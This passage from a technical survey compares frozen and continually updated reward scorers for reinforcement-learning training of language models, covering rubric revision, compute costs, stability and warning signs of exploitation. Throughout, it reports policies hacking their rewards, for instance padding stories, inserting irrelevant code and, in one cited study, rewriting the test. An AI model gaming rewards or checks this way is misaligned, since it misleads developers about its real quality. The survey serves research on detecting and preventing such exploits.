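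This rule of removing criteria that give every response the same score suits GRPO, because those criteria have no effect on the advantages. But it keeps criteria that separate responses even when the difference is irrelevant. It also removes the criterion for a fault once every response has that fault, which is when the exploit has taken over completely.

The control run, which used only the permanent criteria, scored up to 2 points lower on average across the benchmarks, and the gap widened with training. Some of the gap probably came from new facts that the policy's searches had uncovered, so it does not measure resistance to hacking alone. A smaller test shows the correction more directly. When Shao and colleagues trained on a single request to write a survey paper, some responses contained irrelevant Python code. These responses became rarer after the changing rubric gained a criterion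 against such code.

Other researchers have reported less favourable results for DR Tulu's method. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with several kinds of rubric and counted predefined signs of reward hacking. On writing tasks, DR Tulu's method had a hacking rate of 11.0%, lower than the 13.8% and 14.7% for two kinds of fixed rubric. In roleplay, its rate was 9.6%, higher than their 7.4% and 8.5%. Its quality scores were slightly below those of both fixed rubrics on both tasks.

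EvoRS, their own method, can also change how the judge converts criteria into points and combines them. It tries each proposed change on recent responses and keeps the current system if no change improves on it. This lowered the hacking rates to 6.5% and 5.3%. Li, Chen and colleagues also trained a new policy with the final scoring system fixed from the start, a control missing from the Dynalize and MPO experiments. This policy scored 60.6 on roleplay and 56.3 on writing, compared with 65.7 and 57.0 when the scoring system changed during training. Criteria suited to the end of training may be less useful earlier, when the policy has different faults.

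### Patterns that nobody has noticed yet

All these methods react to exploits that the policy has already begun to use. Dynalize's sampling rule illustrates the delay. If a pattern appears independently in 1% of responses, the chance that one review's sample contains it for two or more prompts is about 4%. The chance rises to 47% if the pattern appears in 5% of responses, and to 99% if it appears in 20%. The reviewing model must then recognise the pattern as a fault.

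Exploits are harder to recognize without a reference answer to compare the response with. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the reviewing model a reference answer by GPT-4.1 for each prompt. The reviewing model compares this answer with the policy's highest-scoring response and, if it detects an exploit, rewrites the criterion or adds a rule that cuts the reward to zero. Stronger language models agreed with its decisions about exploits 95.2% of the time when it had the reference answers and 65.3% of the time when it did not.

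Bad corrections can be worse than none. On InfoBench, a test of following instructions, the policy trained with this exploit-repair step scored 77.4% without reference answers and 82.9% with them, compared with 81.2% for a fixed rubric. Under the full CARE method, which also sharpens criteria when it finds no exploit, the policy kept improving for all 300 steps. With the fixed rubric, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Two general rules against hacking, written in advance, delayed the decline until about step 220.

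Some faults are hard to recognise even with a good reference. Dynalize's judge sees one conversation at a time, so it can miss a habit that is harmless in one reply but a problem when most replies share it, such as opening with "Okay". A convincing false statement might pass as a strength. An exploit can also return after its penalty is removed from the list. For example, Dynalize penalised overlong stories at step 25 and again at step 45.

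Developers can avoid the delay for faults they can anticipate. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins, and removing length from PARED's discriminator prevented padding without developers having to detect it during the run.

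## What do the two arrangements cost in stability and compute?

An online scorer does not always need more compute than a frozen one. Computing self-certainty from the current policy takes almost no extra compute, while refitting a separate scorer on every response can double the arithmetic in a training step. Refitting also makes training less stable and harder to reproduce, although several refitted scorers have run without visible problems. Developers can test a frozen scorer thoroughly before training the policy, but the policy may still exploit a scorer that tested well.

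### The arithmetic of one training step

Consider one update in the style of Intuitor, with 896 responses from a policy of 3 billion parameters, and suppose that each response has 500 tokens. That makes 448,000 tokens. In a forward pass, a network reads text and produces its probabilities or its score. This takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter per token:

2 × 3 × 10⁹ × 448,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations

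Training on the responses takes about three times as much computation as generating them, because calculating the weight updates takes roughly as much as two more forward passes. The policy therefore uses about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations to generate the responses and 8.1 × 10¹⁵ to learn from them, or 10.8 × 10¹⁵ in total. These figures leave out the prompts and the extra computation for attention in long texts.

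A separate frozen scorer of the same size must process every response, which adds 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 25%. Its weights take up 6 GB at two bytes per parameter. Refitting it on all the responses adds another 8.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, so scoring and refitting together double the total. Refitting also raises the scorer's memory use to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 48 GB, because training with the usual optimisers requires storing gradients, running averages and a high-precision copy of the weights.

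The table applies the same estimate to other scorers. Operations are in units of 10¹⁵ per update, and every separate network has 3 billion parameters.

| Scorer | Scoring | Refitting | Extra memory | Labels or demonstrations | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 2.7 | 0 | 6 GB | Labels, collected once | KL penalty, stopping point |
| Frozen judge that writes 1,000 tokens per verdict | 8.1 | 0 | 6 GB | None | Judge's prompt |
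| Frozen base model's self-certainty | 0 with a KL penalty, otherwise 2.7 | 0 | 0 or 6 GB | None | KL penalty, stopping point |
| Current policy's self-certainty or vote | About 0 | 0 | About 0 | None | Learning rate, stopping point |
| Slow-moving teacher's vote | 2.7 | About 0 | 0 with a KL penalty, otherwise 6 GB | None | Averaging schedule |
| Reward model, fully refitted | 2.7 | 8.1 | 48 GB | New labels for every refit | Refitting rate, mix of old and new data |
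| Reward model, final layers refitted | 2.7 | About 0 | Just over 6 GB | New labels, or the scorer's own | Refitting rate |
| Discriminator, fully refitted | 2.7 | About 8.1 | 48 GB | Demonstrations, collected once | Warm-up, refitting rate, inputs |

Self-certainty from the current policy takes little extra compute because training already calculates the next-token probabilities. The only precaution needed is to reduce them to one number per token immediately, because the vocabulary has about 152,000 entries and storing every probability for this batch would take about 136 GB.

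Scoring with a frozen base model adds little compute if training already runs that model on every response to calculate a KL penalty. The frozen and online scorers that Zhao and colleagues compared would therefore have needed about the same compute. If developers drop the penalty, as Damani and colleagues did on two of their three tasks, they have to load and run the base model just for scoring.

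### Why operation counts can mislead

The slowly updated teacher in Co-rewarding appears to need as much compute as a frozen reward model, but it probably takes longer. A reward model processes all the tokens of a response at once, whereas the teacher generates its own responses one token at a time. Huang and colleagues note that sampling already accounts for most of the compute in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues have the teacher generate as many responses as the policy, which doubles the sampling.

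Judges that write out their reasoning have the same problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, finds that they usually use much more compute per call than reward models that output a number directly, because a verdict can take hundreds or thousands of tokens. In the table, the frozen judge needs three times as many operations as the frozen reward model.

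Developers can avoid some of this delay by scoring one batch while the policy samples the next. *RM-R1* (2025), which introduces a reward model that reasons before judging, notes that each step then takes only as long as the slower stage. If sampling takes 60 seconds and scoring takes 50, the two stages take 60 seconds instead of 110. However, the policy then samples each batch before learning from the previous one.

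### What the methods spend in practice

In practice, methods rarely refit the whole scorer on every response. Cooper scores 16 responses per problem but refits its reward model on only one pair of them, so it trains on about an eighth as much text as it scores. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as scoring, so refitting takes about three-eighths as much arithmetic as scoring, plus the computation needed to rewrite a correct response into a wrong one. Hong and colleagues give no run times, but they say the overhead could hinder larger runs.

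R2M saves more by refitting only a small attention network and the final scoring layer. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the attention network has about 34 million parameters, or 0.4% of the reward model's size. Huang and colleagues found that R2M added little running time or peak memory to ordinary training and needed far less of both than a full refit. For the comparison with a full refit, they switched off the policy's gradient calculations to avoid running out of memory.

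VARL is closer to the compute-heavy end of the range. Its discriminator starts as a copy of the policy's starting model, and each discriminator batch contains 1,024 texts, as many as the policy generates per step. The discriminator also trains alone for the first 20 steps, which adds noticeable compute to runs that pass once through 15,000 to 25,000 prompts, 128 at a time. For stories, another language model must first describe the texts given to the discriminator.

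The operation counts leave out the cost of new human labels. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, every round needed 1,000 new comparisons. Keeping all the old ones was the most effective choice, but it meant training reward models on a total of 10,000 comparisons over four rounds, counting repeats, instead of 4,000. Scoring with all four reward models would also take four times the compute and memory of using only the newest, whereas averaging their weights produces a single model to run.

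### Why a changing scorer can destabilise training

When a scorer changes, the same score no longer represents the same quality. In Cooper, the average reward stayed near 0.5 while the policy's accuracy improved. A policy that had stopped learning could have produced the same flat curve. GRPO's updates avoid this problem as long as one version of the scorer rates every response in a group, but developers still cannot pick the best checkpoint by comparing rewards from different steps.

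If a scorer changes too slowly, the policy has time to exploit it. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the frozen self-certainty score worked for about 100 updates before the policy exploited it, and Cooper's frozen reward model worked for about 120 steps. Refitting the scorer every 200 steps would have been too late in either run.

If a discriminator learns too quickly, it may identify every policy response and score them all near zero. If the scores in a group ranged from 0.001 to 0.003, for example, no advantage could exceed 0.002 in the method of Damani and colleagues, which does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, and the policy would hardly learn. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which would scale these differences up to the usual size of advantages even if they were noise. A discriminator trained only on the newest responses can also lose its ability to detect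 an old exploit, which the policy may then rediscover.

Huang and colleagues describe a related problem in R2M. Late in training, the responses to a prompt become alike, and the reward model gives them nearly the same score. The problem was worse with R2M than with a frozen reward model. To widen the gaps between scores, they added a term to the reward model's objective. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 34.5% with the term and 32.3% without it.

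The term may not work for the stated reason, because it standardises the scores before measuring their spread, so doubling every gap between scores leaves it unchanged. Instead, it favours one response standing out from the rest. This helps if that response is the best one, but could reinforce the scorer's error if it is an exploit.

### Controls and the evidence for them

The most direct way to reduce instability is to limit how much the scorer changes. Damani and colleagues update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%. They also train it only on responses that pass the verifier, so that it does not use its capacity to recognise obvious failures. They say that such measures reduced instability but did not eliminate it. Their main runs used the measures together, so we cannot tell how much each one helped. Better evidence comes from Han and colleagues'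 puzzle experiment, where refitting only the critic's output layers gave higher accuracy than refitting the whole critic.

The reward formula also affects stability. Damani and colleagues compared four formulas mathematically and chose D itself, the only one that is both always positive and bounded. A reward of log[D / (1 − D)] would, in theory, push the policy directly toward the demonstrations, but it can be negative, while a failed response gets 0 in VARL. If D is 0.2, a correct response would get −1.39, so the policy would get a higher reward for failing. This formula also has no upper or lower limit, and extreme rewards make the policy's updates erratic.

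Replay, which mixes old data into each refit, is meant to stop the scorer from forgetting. Half of VARL's replayed responses are recent, and the other half come from a roughly uniform sample of all passing responses so far. If every step produced the same number of passing responses, the first ten steps would still supply about 10% of that second half at step 100.

The evidence for replay is weaker than its popularity might suggest. In a simulation by Wolf and colleagues, a mixture of old and new comparisons did only slightly better than the same number of new ones.

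The evidence is stronger for resetting the policy, which was the most reliable choice in the same simulation. A partial reset, which discards less of the earlier training, worked much better with the larger reward model, perhaps because that model was harder to exploit and left the policy in better condition for the next round.

Early stopping needs no extra training, and many of the policies described earlier peaked before they collapsed. But developers need some measure of quality other than the reward to know when to stop.

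The right settings also differ between models. Damani and colleagues trained their Qwen policies without a KL penalty, but their Llama policy needed one to train stably.

### Refitted scorers that stayed stable

Refitting can cause instability, but does not always do so. The score of Cooper's reward model on a benchmark of labelled responses varied by less than half a percentage point while the model was being updated. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the answer-checking program, whose reliable labels meant each update reinforced the distinction between right and wrong answers. PRIME's updated scorer became more accurate during training, and PARED's refitted discriminator kept response length close to that of the demonstrations.

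All three scorers learned from program verdicts or demonstrations that the policy could not alter. This is consistent with the idea that such outside signals keep a changing scorer from drifting, but does not prove it. VARL had both demonstrations and a verifier, yet its story lengths still oscillated when the discriminator received the full text.

### What developers gain by freezing the scorer

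Developers can test a frozen scorer once, and the results apply to every training step. They can check whether it prefers long answers, record its version and give the same file to another team. Anyone with the response and the scorer can recompute the reward later. Developers can also use the same scale to compare two policies trained months apart.

Reproducing a reward from an online scorer requires the version of the scorer that was in use at that step. Saving a 3-billion-parameter scorer after each of Intuitor's 58 updates would take about 350 GB, and saving it after every step of a 1,000-step run would take 6 TB. Self-certainty also requires saved models, but these are versions of the policy. R2M requires both the updated parts of the reward model and the policy that supplied the hidden states. Methods that change only a written rubric or a list of penalties are much easier to audit,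 because a complete history of the text takes almost no space.

Developers can track changes in an online scorer by having every version score the same fixed set of responses. A sudden shift in those scores would show that the scorer had changed, even if the policy had not. But like the tests of a frozen scorer, this set may not contain the responses that the policy will learn to write.

### An accurate scorer that was unsafe to optimise

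*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gives a clear example of this weakness in simulated robot control rather than language model training. A planner searches for actions that a frozen reward model rates highly. It starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, makes 256 random variations on that policy's plan, and scores each one. It then averages the plans, weighting each in proportion to exp(score/λ), and carries out the first action. This has the same form as the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with λ in place of β. Lowering λ makes the planner favour high-scoring plans more strongly.

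In a drawer-opening task, the reward model learned from 300 pairs of clips that one of the researchers had compared without knowing their true scores. It predicted 97% of held-out judgements correctly. But under hard search, the robot failed in all 20 runs and earned 76% less true reward than the imitating policy, which succeeded in all 10 of its runs. With gentle search, the same reward model caused no failures.

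The researcher could not choose between the clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true reward, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Removing 55 pairs at random gave the same result, but when they removed those 55 instead, the robot never opened the drawer. Held-out accuracy mostly measures whether a scorer can tell clearly different responses apart, but an optimiser soon has to choose among fairly similar ones.

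A mathematical result explains which kind of accuracy matters. As the search becomes harder, the average true reward changes at the rate

d(average true reward) / d(1/λ) = Cov(true reward, score)

where the covariance is taken over plans drawn according to their current weights. Harder search helps while the scorer ranks those plans in broadly the right order, and it starts to do harm when the covariance turns negative. The same identity holds for an ideal KL-penalised policy with a fixed reward, so what matters there is how well the scorer ranks the policy's current responses to a prompt.

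Held-out accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a scorer rates a planner's own proposals. One scorer for a drawer task had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true rewards of the proposals. For a simulated hopping robot, the correlation between scores and true rewards was 0.08 on individual steps in the labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals.

Bakshi and Bose therefore tested the scorer on 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the scorer orders a share c of the pairs correctly, they estimate the correlation as sin[π(c − ½)]. At 50% the estimate is zero and the planner does not search, while at 60% it is 0.31. With rankings taken from true rewards, this rule kept 86–94% of the imitating policy's reward on the drawer task and a similar one, with no failures. The rule was also cautious, so it lost some of the benefit on a task where hard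 search helped.

With only 100 pairs, a c of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.59. The results also depended on who ranked the pairs. When the researcher who had labelled the training data also ranked them, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the planner searched very little and opened the drawer every time.

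The study also supports refitting. Bakshi and Bose trained one scorer on 500 pairs from the original data and another on a set in which half of those pairs were replaced with pairs from the planner's own behaviour. Under hard search, the average true reward was 504 with the first scorer and 834 with the second. These are small networks in simulated tasks, and most results come from ten runs, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. The finding about held-out accuracy probably does carry over, since Cooper's frozen reward model also passed its benchmark and then failed in training.

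### Measurements that can warn of exploitation

The most useful measurements look at what the policy is producing now. The table lists some for each type of scorer.

| Scorer | Warning sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | The reward jumps while accuracy on separately checked problems stalls or falls | In Hong and colleagues, the reward neared 1 as accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% |
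| Any reward model | It disagrees with independent judgements on pairs of current responses | Bakshi and Bose could predict early gains or losses from its ranking of current proposals |
| Refitted reward model | The distribution of its scores moves away from that of a trusted scorer | Wolf and colleagues found growing differences that average scores did not show |
| Discriminator | Its AUC falls far below 0.5, or response length swings | The AUC fell to 0.076 with PARED's frozen discriminator, and lengths swung in VARL |
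| Self-computed reward | Responses shrink or repeat, or the reward stops agreeing with a few known answers | Jin and colleagues saw lengths collapse, and He and colleagues saw agreement fall |
| Judge with written criteria | One pattern spreads across unrelated prompts | Replies opening with "Okay" reached about 60% in the Dynalize study |

The policy's hidden states may also help detect exploitation. Huang and colleagues sorted responses by hand into exploits and normal answers, then compared their hidden states. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploits and 0.75 among normal answers, but only 0.45 between the two groups. A detector might use this difference, although it would need examples of the exploit first, and a new exploit could have different hidden states.

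KL divergence is a less reliable sign of exploitation. It can stay low during exploitation because a cheating response may share most of its tokens with an honest one. Damani and colleagues give this as one reason the KL penalty failed to stop their policy from rewriting the test. A high KL divergence doesn't prove exploitation either, since R2M's policies moved further from their starting point and still won more comparisons.

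Disagreement among several reward models can also understate their error. In the robot experiments, it did so by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels made the same mistakes. On some tasks, the scorer's own estimate fell along with the true reward during exploitation instead of rising, as plans that had looked good when the planner chose them turned out badly.

Checking current responses also requires labels. Judging 100 pairs every 25 steps would take 1,000 comparisons over a 250-step run, as many as Wolf and colleagues used to retrain their reward model in each round. Using the same comparisons to retrain the scorer would make the check less reliable, because a scorer tends to reproduce the labels it was trained on, including the wrong ones. At least some of the comparisons should be kept out of retraining, preferably ones from people who did not label the training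 data.
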